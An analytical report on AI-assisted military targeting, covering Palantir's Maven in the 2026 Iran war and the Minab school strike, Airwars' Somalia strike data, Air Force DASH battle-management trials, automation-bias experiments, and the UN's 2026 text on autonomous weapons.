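O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, an analysis for Newsweek, reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 by the one-month mark. The Washington Institute, citing a CENTCOM fact sheet, says it took 38 days to reach 13,000. Pentagon officials said that forces had used Maven to identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*.

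| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 20 people matching 2,000 | Staffing with Maven, in exercises |
| Target lists in minutes instead of hours | The duration of one planning step with Maven |
| Hours or days cut to seconds | Processes that Cooper did not specify |
| Warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds | Delivery of intelligence, which is separate from choosing targets |
| 2,000 targets struck with Maven in 96 hours | How widely US forces used Maven |
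| 1,000 targets in a day, 13,000 in about a month | The output of the whole campaign |

The last two rows coincide with Maven's use but do not measure its effect, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range, how many crews can fly, and how strong the enemy's air defences are. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's more careful claim that AI was part of the reason for the first day's total.

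According to the totals, the pace also fell quickly. If all the counts cover the same campaign, forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, about 330 a day over the next three days, and between 320 and 420 a day after that, depending on whether striking all 13,000 targets took 38 days or 30. Planners had prepared the first day's list before the war, when they were not under attack. The system drafts a list in minutes, so it is unlikely to have limited the later pace to a few hundred targets a day.

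O'Connor cites Axios reporting that by July, Cooper had told the White House that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

### From finding targets to approving them

American targeting has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match targets to aims and weapons), lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The Los Angeles Times reports that Maven now sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. People still do something at each step, but it is often a different kind of work:

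| Step | Work without Maven | Work with Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Watch the video and mark objects | Confirm or reject marked objects |
| Fusion | Search several databases and compare the entries | Read a combined entry |
| Ranking | Argue over which targets matter most | Adjust a proposed order |
| Weapon matching | Look up what is available and suitable | Accept or change a recommendation |
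| Approval | Review a file that colleagues assembled | Review a file that software helped to assemble |

The change in the last row may be the most important, though it looks the smallest. An officer who approves a file relies on the people who built it to notice anything odd. An analyst who spends two hours searching for information about a compound may come across a photograph of children outside it, even if nobody asked her to look for one. If software builds the file in a minute, someone has to be explicitly assigned to look for such signs.

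Cooper has stated the military's position that humans retain final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Nothing in the published reporting contradicts him. But a person can have full authority and still lack the time or information to use it well, as the Patriot crews did. Feldstein calls the time that operators have to review the intelligence "exceedingly small".

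An approval adds protection only if the reviewer knows or checks something that the file does not contain. If the file lists a target as a "naval facility", a lawyer can confirm that naval facilities are lawful targets, and a commander can confirm that destroying one serves the plan. If the label is wrong, neither would discover it, and a third reviewer with the same file wouldn't either.

### The school in Minab

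On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives 156 deaths, including 120 children, and a United Nations mission counted 157. Livingstone's March report, based on UN and Iranian officials, gave at least 168.

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed and recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

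In late February 2026 staff entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. It then passed through the remaining reviews.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Most of what is known about it comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, in an article the Los Angeles Times also carried. They describe smaller failures that accumulated: outdated intelligence, a compressed timetable, too much reliance on Maven, and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

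#### The database

In March, Livingstone reported that early findings pointed to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency and to human error, not to AI. The later accounts agree about the origin of the mistake. If the database had listed the site as a school, it would presumably never have reached Maven as a potential target. There is no published account of image recognition misidentifying the school as a barracks.

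Such errors also predate AI targeting. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA misidentified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency. Databases that should have stopped the strike still listed the embassy's previous address.

#### The checks

An outdated record leads to a strike only if nobody catches the error. Commercial satellite images showed the pitch and the walls, so anyone who had looked at a recent image to check whether the building was still military would have had a good chance of noticing that the label was out of date.

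The people most likely to ask that question were in the military's civilian-harm teams, which map the civilian surroundings of a target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these units, and CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one. The team did not review the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve it. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory. The Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether a review would have been enough.

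A rough calculation suggests that the staff cuts mattered. If looking at a recent image of one planned target takes 15 minutes, looking at images of 1,000 targets takes 250 hours. Ten people working ten hours a day could finish in two and a half days, while one person would need 25 days.

The short timetable was also a choice. A Patriot crew had about a minute to decide because it believed a missile was coming, but the Minab site was a fixed building and the United States picked the date of the attack. Staff could have checked the site weeks earlier, before the administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault.

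#### The software

Maven's role is harder to establish. Officials said some CENTCOM personnel expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in those data, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Both accounts could be true, since the software may have worked as designed while its users believed it did something else. That would be a failure of understandability, much like when a Patriot officer did not realise that "ready" would mean "fire". It could have happened without machine learning, because users can have false expectations of an ordinary database. The name "AI" may have encouraged such expectations, though no published evidence shows that it did.

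Maven may also have contributed by making the timetable possible. If the list had still taken staff many hours to prepare, planners might have struck fewer sites on the first day or had more people check each one. But they might equally have skipped the checks anyway to meet the deadline.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. If so, such a check was technically feasible, and the Minab record was probably not the only bad one.

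Most plausibly, the error came from the database and went uncaught because checks were missing. Maven helped to shorten the time for checking, and some users relied on it for a task it wasn't performing. How much weight to give these last two factors depends on the unpublished report. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, but a person can still base that decision on a false label.

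The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It did not treat the software as an excuse. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that both this strike and another that day in Lamerd, which killed 22 people, were war crimes. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the finding is not binding.

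### Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether Maven makes civilian harm more or less likely in general. Airwars tried to find out by comparing two periods in Somalia, where it has tracked alleged American strikes since 2007. Shabibi's study, published in November 2026, takes the two years before December 2017, when Maven arrived at Baledogle air base, and the two years after. Bot Mutiny reports the counts:

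| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also grew 2.4-fold. Before Maven, each strike killed about 0.39 civilians on average. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

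The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. The share went from about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the risk per strike had not changed, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in four. The number of strikes rose far too much for chance to explain, so the main question is why US forces attacked so much more often.

Shabibi suggests a possible link to Maven, since the programme's goals included finding more targets and speeding up attacks. He also names other causes. In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. It also made more use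 of private contractors.

The rules had begun to change even earlier. In 2016, the New York Times reported that the Obama administration had quietly widened its authority for air strikes in Somalia to protect American and African troops, according to The War Horse, a news site that covers the US military. That change falls within the study's "before" period, so the comparison lacks a stable baseline.

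Later strike totals also suggest that policy was the larger influence. According to The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*, there were 219 strikes in Trump's first term, 51 in Joe Biden's four years, and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. The Pentagon kept developing Maven throughout, so if the software had been the main cause of the increase, strikes would probably not have fallen by three-quarters under Biden. Maven could still have helped an administration that wanted more strikes find enough targets.

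Another difficulty is that some deaths in the study's second period may not have involved AI. On 1 April 2018, an American drone strike near El Buur killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes a task force that watched live video of everyone who got into the pickup truck, logged their movements, and mistook the woman and child for an adult man. In this account, people watching a screen made the error. Airwars rightly counts these deaths, but they are poor evidence about AI unless someone can show that Maven played a part.

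The counts are also disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command (AFRICOM) admitted to only two civilian casualties, Luul and Mariam, from hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade. Yet AFRICOM's own documents listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019. AFRICOM's figure is hard to believe, although Airwars also relies on reports that are difficult to verify in areas under al-Shabab's control. If reporters and monitors paid more attention to Somalia after 2017, some of the increase could come from better recording.

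Airwars cannot separate these explanations, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi says this makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. If the Pentagon disclosed this information, researchers could compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules and in the same months. Even a monthly count would help, because if strikes rose soon after the rules changed and did not rise further when Maven arrived, the software would look less important.

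Shabibi (2026), in The Intercept's version of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is the study's main finding, and it is a weaker claim than that AI killed more people. It is a fair answer to people who claim Maven had those benefits, but the data cannot show whether Maven caused harm or prevented it. For example, 153 strikes under the looser rules might have killed 100 civilians without Maven.

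### Could faster analysis protect civilians?

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The company profits from Maven and offered no figures, but the idea is reasonable. Software could compare every proposed target with recent images, lists of schools and hospitals, and notes in systems that analysts rarely open. In Minab, nobody connected a database entry with a remark from 2019. Computers are better than people under a deadline at making that kind of connection across thousands of records.

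Slow human analysis is also a poor benchmark for safety. The task force in Somalia had spent months developing targets before it killed Luul and Mariam. A 2021 drone strike in Kabul also rested on a misidentification. It killed ten civilians and led the Biden administration to build up the civilian-harm teams.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, accepts neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic version. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies current military tasks can make the same error faster. He thinks checking a decision afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made it. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't build them.

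The history of Maven largely supports him. The military first asked for software to find objects in video, then for a system to turn intelligence into strikes more quickly. The function that looks for reasons not to strike came after Minab. Brennan sensibly argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, but they also need time and a second source of information to act on their doubts.

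Whether faster analysis protects civilians therefore depends on what commanders do with the time it saves. If Maven cuts the preparation of a list from five hours to ten minutes, staff could use the remaining time to examine the list or to prepare more lists. Before the attack on Iran, there was pressure to produce more targets. Palantir's new function could change that balance somewhat because checking with it takes little effort, but an unnamed source's remark about "some anomalies" doesn't show how well it works. To judge it, outsiders would need to know how many faulty records it flags, how many it misses, and how often a commander removes a target because of it.

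## Experiments on machine speed and human judgement

The US Air Force has compared the same staff working with and without targeting software in simulated battles, a comparison that the wars in Gaza and Iran do not offer. It did this in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Political scientists have also run experiments on how often people accept a machine's wrong advice. This section covers both the trials and the experiments because the Air Force has published much more about how fast its software is than about how well people check it.

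### The DASH trials

A DASH trial usually lasts two weeks and takes place in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. Several companies and an Air Force team each build a software tool for one step of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. Battle managers use the tools in simulated battles and tell the programmers what to change.

In the first trial, in April 2025, battle managers played through a scenario without software tools and then through similar ones with them. An article from the Air Force's public affairs staff, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that average decision time fell seven-fold and that the software made errors about as often as people did. The runs with the tools came second, so practice may account for some of the gain in speed.

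In DASH 2, held in July 2025, the tools had to find the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. One task might need two weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft to support them and a data link. According to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the tools gave recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times more options than teams of people working without them, and were about as accurate as those teams. Two of the seven teams built tools that each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

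Other accounts of the same trial give different ratios. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, whose reporter watched part of the trial, quotes a battle manager who needed about ten minutes without the tools. It also quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trials, as saying that the machines were 16 times faster. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The outlet converted this into a 400-fold difference in plans per minute. The software was clearly much faster, but none of these ratios measures how long a person needed to check a plan.

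General Claude also said that some of the AI plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as not accounting for the kind of sensor needed in particular weather. The reporter added that such errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. That is plausible, but neither said how often the battle managers missed one.

His account is compatible with the claim that accuracy was on par, because people's plans also contain errors. But if the error rates are equal, generating 30 times as many options also generates 30 times as many wrong ones. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that one company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and that a single fix would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones.

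How much this matters depends on how the tools ranked the options. A batch of 6,000 solutions to 20 problems averages 300 per problem, more than any battle manager will read. A person chose from the ranked list, so an invalid plan matters mainly if it ranks near the top, where it may be chosen and carried out. The share of top-ranked options that were valid would therefore be more useful than an average across all options, but the Air Force's account does not give it.

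In DASH 3, in September 2025, the tools had to produce whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route with its timing, fuel, refuelling and supporting forces. Operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom took part. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took around 19 minutes, and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard.

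Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Even if evaluators had scored only 50 human plans, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. But the conditions favoured the software, as Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The Air Force had deliberately picked problems outside the operators' normal training. Most of the operators knew air operations, but they also had to protect a drifting Navy vessel and investigate an odd electromagnetic signal. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They had about 20 pages of documents to absorb and an hour to solve the problems, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. The data were also new to the software, but the company behind the best tool had tidied every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance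 into a form its algorithm could use.

The 97% is also the best tool's result, whereas the 48% is for the people as a group. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team. The Air Force designed the scenario, scored the plans and announced the results, and it has an interest in the programme's success. Organisers added weather effects by hand because the simulation could not fully include them. DASH 3 was therefore a weak test of the kind of error General Claude had described.

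"Valid" here means that a plan makes tactical sense, not that its target is lawful.

Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software performed each step with 97% reliability and nobody corrected errors along the way, about 67% of the plans would be free of errors.

The Air Force has since begun to link its tools. In a trial in May 2026, three tools in sequence identified objects, matched weapons or other capabilities to them and drew up courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a battle manager, Captain Adam Sochia, as saying that his team could now complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space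 Force integration*, which covers the next trial, quotes an Air Force scientist as saying that a well-designed human-machine team frees up operators' mental resources, but gives no figures for speed or validity.

### How often people follow wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in a military setting, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds. In most of these they gave an answer, received advice from what the survey called an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively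 tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their knowledge of AI and experience with it. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% somewhere in the lower middle of the scale, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

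These rates measure reliance, which isn't always a mistake, because some participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice.

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could verify the answer from the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes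 to AI, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%).

The cadets were less than half as likely to go along with a wrong answer, but the cause is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think training and familiarity with AI helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. West Point also selects its students, and the civilians took the test in 2022, before chatbots were widespread. The cadets' practice score was 77% and the civilians' was 52%, which suggests that the cadets understood the task better or tried harder. The statistical adjustment for practice scores reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

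The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is doubtful because the number of trials analysed is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, so many of the "rejections" may come from participants who were right from the start and had no reason to switch. The same counting would make the bias figures too low, because participants whose answers were already wrong could not be led astray by wrong advice.

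Motivation may matter as much as training. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker evidence or none. An officer choosing a target has far more at stake, so the percentages from surveys could overstate the problem in war. They could also understate it, because nobody in these experiments was tired, frightened or under orders to produce more targets.

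### Does hurry make it worse?

Experiments do not consistently support the usual theory that time pressure makes people rely more on machines by using up their attention. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias among pathologists, cites a 2008 study that found more dependence on automation under time pressure and a 2022 study that found less. It concludes that the effect may vary with the task.

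Horowitz and Kahn's experiment cannot settle whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI when identifying targets. Participants had ten seconds to identify each aircraft in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones, and in the harder rounds they changed their answers on AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. But the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so less time, a worse picture or fatigue could each have produced the difference. The comparison with the cadets used only the easier rounds, so it cannot show the effect of less time either.

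A DASH trial could provide better evidence because it already has trained operators, realistic stress and evaluators who know which plans are invalid. The organisers could give some battle managers one minute to choose from a ranked list and others ten minutes, then count how often each group picked an invalid plan. This would measure the effect of time on the people who will use such tools.

### When proposals outnumber checks

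Even if time pressure did not affect reviewers' judgement, they could check only a limited number of proposed strikes in an hour. Suppose five reviewers each need six minutes to check a proposal properly, so together they can check 50 an hour. Suppose also that one proposal in ten is wrong, and that a proper check catches 90% of the wrong ones. The number of reviewers stays the same as the software produces proposals faster, and the reviewers approve any they have no time to check.

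| Proposals per hour | Time available for each | Share properly checked | Wrong proposals caught | Wrong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 minutes | 100% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3 minutes | 50% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 500 | 36 seconds | 10% | 4.5 | 45.5 |
| 3,000 | 6 seconds | 1.7% | 4.5 | 295.5 |

The number of errors caught stays the same because it depends on the staff. Even if better software cut the error rate from 10% to 3%, roughly that of the best tool in DASH 3, the reviewers would still approve about 14 wrong proposals out of 500 an hour. To bring that back down to 0.5 an hour, the software could be wrong only about once in 900 proposals.

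The reviewers in the table check a sample. They could instead skim everything and defer to the software unless something looks odd. If the chance of catching an error rises in proportion to the time spent, skimming catches exactly as many errors as sampling. In practice, skimming works for blatant errors but not for subtle ones. A reviewer might notice a tank on an air mission within seconds, but would need to look up the forecast and the sensor's limits to find the kind of mistake General Claude described. The 20-second approvals reported in Gaza would be an extreme case of skimming, though Kahn and colleagues consider the report probably inaccurate.

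Deferring may also become a habit as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In DASH 3, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was sceptical of the tools at first but came to trust them, although she described some of their plans as only "about 80% solutions". Such trust is reasonable as long as she keeps checking the plans for what they miss.

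The remaining possibility is to move the staff from in the loop to on the loop, so that they supervise many strikes instead of approving each one. With the same five reviewers, a proposal that nobody has looked at then goes ahead, whereas in the loop it waits if the rule is enforced, and the extra speed is largely wasted.

Some researchers welcome this change. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that demands for human control assume machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They propose a model closer to mission command, in which a commander states the aim, the acceptable risk and the constraints, and subordinates decide how to proceed. Their argument is about how armies should organise themselves, and they did not test it in an experiment. They accept that machines meet some principles of mission command only in certain contexts.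 Software that does not account for the weather will not warn a commander when the weather makes a plan unworkable, as a good subordinate would.

The arithmetic applies to decisions, and more options do not always mean more decisions. The 6,000 solutions in DASH 2 were for about 20 problems, so the battle managers had about 20 choices to make. They could have used the time they saved to check the top few options for each problem. Sochia's five or six taskings in the time of one do mean more decisions, because each tasking is a separate decision. If his team works at that pace all day, it has about ten minutes for each tasking instead of nearly an hour.

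### What could help

The comparison between cadets and civilians is the best evidence that training helps, though the cause of the difference is in doubt, as already mentioned. Horowitz and Kahn found, however, that people with a little background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none. That is a reason to teach people how a particular tool fails, which the Patriot crews' instructors had neglected to do, and to be wary of a general introduction to AI. It doesn't prove that a short course would do harm, because nobody followed the same people as they learned.

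DASH also showed a limit of training. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that the trial had made him consider space, naval and cyber options he would not have thought of, but that he lacked the training to use other services' systems fully. Much of the software's value lies in suggesting options outside the user's expertise, which the user is least able to check.

A forced delay, in which the software will not accept an approval until some minutes have passed, would prevent 20-second approvals, but a reviewer could still wait out the delay without looking at anything. It might be better to require reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's answer. Both aircraft experiments used that order, which may have kept reliance down, though neither included a group that saw the advice first. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective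 designs make users verify the output independently. According to the same review, overly simple or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. In DASH 2 the tools often gave reasons for their rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that this made battle managers more confident, but it is unknown whether it made them more accurate.

Displaying the software's uncertainty has a similar weakness. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while civilians of the same age hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets' response was sensible, but the adviser described as extensively tested was no more likely to be right, because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random. A real system's confidence score can mislead in the same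 way, as the Air Force's experimental target classifier showed.

More reviewers would help, but in the example, properly checking 500 proposals an hour would take 50 people, and checking 3,000 would take 300. Extra people who see only the same file add little, as in the reviews before Minab, but a weather specialist might catch the sensor problem.

It may be easier to limit the number of proposals. If the staff can check 50 an hour, the software could submit only its best 50. Written rules could also reject some bad plans before anyone sees them, such as plans that use a sensor in weather in which it does not work. These rules catch only errors that somebody has anticipated, but they work however fast the software produces plans. The company in DASH 2 that could have gone from 70% to more than 90% with one fix evidently had an error that such a rule could catch.

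### Are people the weaker judges?

One could argue from the DASH 3 figures that a hurried person should not check the software at all. Ohlund observed that the documents overwhelmed people, who forgot or misremembered them, whereas "the computer does not forget".

The argument has some force. Suppose a hurried reviewer catches half of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. If a tool produces 1,000 plans and 97% are valid, the reviewer stops 15 of the 30 bad plans and rejects 97 good ones. Losing more than six good responses to prevent one bad one could be disastrous when a salvo of missiles is incoming, but it could be well worth it if the bad plan would kill a family.

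The same reviewer is much more useful if the tool is worse. When only 70% of the tool's plans are valid, she stops 150 bad plans and 70 good ones. A tool that scored 97% on carefully prepared data may do far worse outside the test, as the image classifiers did. If it does, removing her because of that score would remove a safeguard where the score no longer holds.

DASH 3 also measured how well people write plans under stress, which is different from how well they judge machine-written plans. Checking a plan can be easier than writing one, just as confirming a route on a map is easier than finding one, but it can be harder if the plan is long and relies on equipment the checker has never used. The Air Force's published results do not include the comparison that would settle the question, between the validity of the plans people finally chose with the tool's help and the validity of the tool's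 own first choice.

In DASH 3, the organisers limited the time for decisions to make the exercise realistic, but in a planned attack, such as the one at Minab, the attacker can choose how much time to allow. If people judge poorly when given one minute and well when given 30, a commander who can wait has a reason to allow the longer time.

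## The United Nations text on autonomous weapons, 2025–2026

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva adopted a set of "elements" for a possible international instrument. It based them on autonomy, meaning what a weapon does without a person, rather than on AI, meaning how the weapon's software arrives at a target. The choice affects which systems are covered, since Patriot in automatic mode falls only under a rule about autonomy and Lavender only under a rule about machine learning.

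The group had met for 30 days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists versions from December 2025 and from June, July and September 2026. The group decides by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 member states could block a sentence. On the last day, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice of leaving the official date unchanged while talks continue past the deadline, and delegates reached agreement overnight. The agreement is non-binding, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports.

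### Which weapons count

The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the adopted description in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The description covers weapons and other equipment "operating together" if they can, without their operator stepping in, identify, select and engage a target in a way that kills. It does not mention AI. Nigeria's delegate praised a slightly earlier draft as "technologically neutral", according to a United Nations transcript.

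Before the adoption, in den Bosch put on record how the group understood this paragraph. According to the United Nations' speech-recognition transcript, whether a system counts depends on what it can do, regardless of what it was designed for. Patriot would therefore seem to count even in semi-automatic mode, since its crew can switch it to automatic, and so would a Kargu-2 flying in manual mode if its software can also select targets. The practical advantage is that an inspector can establish what a weapon can do by examining it, but may never learn which mode a crew used.

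The emphasis on capability also eases an old dispute over the word "lethal". SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word in 2025, while most states wanted to delete it. The main description now includes loss of life, but a Harpy aimed at a radar would still fit that description because the weapon can kill the radar's crew.

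Setting a general target profile does not exempt a weapon, but choosing a "specific group of targets" apparently does. In den Bosch's example of such a group was a particular formation that the attack's planners had identified. If an officer sees a tank column and fires a BONUS shell at it, she is attacking a specific group. If she fires the same shell at a wood where she expects tanks, the shell selects from a class of targets, and the description covers the shell. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that only capability matters, because the shell's capability is the same in both cases.

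Mines are another borderline case. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, reports that states argued in one session over adding "identify" to the description. If the description required a weapon to identify, select and engage targets, a government could claim that it excludes mines because a pressure plate only reacts to weight. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats selecting a target without human intervention as the core of the definition, which would include mines. The December version left room to exclude certain types of systems later, and mines already have their own protocol under the same convention.

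Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which limited the description to parts that a weapon needs in order to work. Sari warns that the new phrase, "operating together", might also cover a distant sensor or an analysis program that merely happens to supply data for an attack. Governments might then have to check whether such equipment is lawful, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires for new weapons. In den Bosch maintained that the two phrases meant the same, but Sari doubts it.

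The text does not cover decision-support software on its own. SIPRI confirms this for an earlier version of the rolling text, and the adopted wording also covers only systems that engage targets without a person. It would therefore not cover Lavender or Maven as long as people decide on each strike. Conn and colleagues warned of this gap in 2025, arguing that a focus on lethal autonomous weapons could let risky systems escape legal attention even though their use might greatly increase civilian deaths. A rule tied to machine learning, however, would not cover the buried mine or the Patriot system of 2003.

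### What changed between December and September

The group had provisionally agreed an earlier version in December 2025. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists several provisions that states removed before the adoption, and in den Bosch explained other changes to delegates:

| Subject | December 2025 | Adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
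| Link between the parts | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" |
| Knowledge of the weapon | States should ensure that its capabilities, limitations and effects are understood | Its use and anticipated effects can be understood |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular the law of armed conflict | The law of armed conflict |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
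| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | No reference |
| Manufacture and transfer | States shall refrain if a weapon cannot be used lawfully | Paragraph removed |

Human Rights Watch also says that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. None of these words appears in the December version, so drafters apparently added them in 2026 and then removed them. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, shows that in den Bosch tried to save a paragraph containing terms that some delegations did not accept as agreed legal language. He did not name the terms in that speech, but his description fits these four words.

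The Patriot case shows why the change from "are understood" to "can be understood" matters. Before the war, the US Army had test results showing that Patriot misclassified aircraft, so someone could have understood this limitation, but the crews did not. In den Bosch's reason for the change was that nobody can easily ensure understanding. That is true of what a soldier is thinking, but an army can still test what its crews understand before it deploys them.

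The December version of the text by the GGE on LAWS prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. This is predictability in the broad sense, since it concerns outcomes and does not require anyone to know how the software reached its decision. The text's only provisions on explanation call for understandable interfaces and procedures to investigate incidents. It also recommends testing, including realistic simulations, and a new review after any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets.

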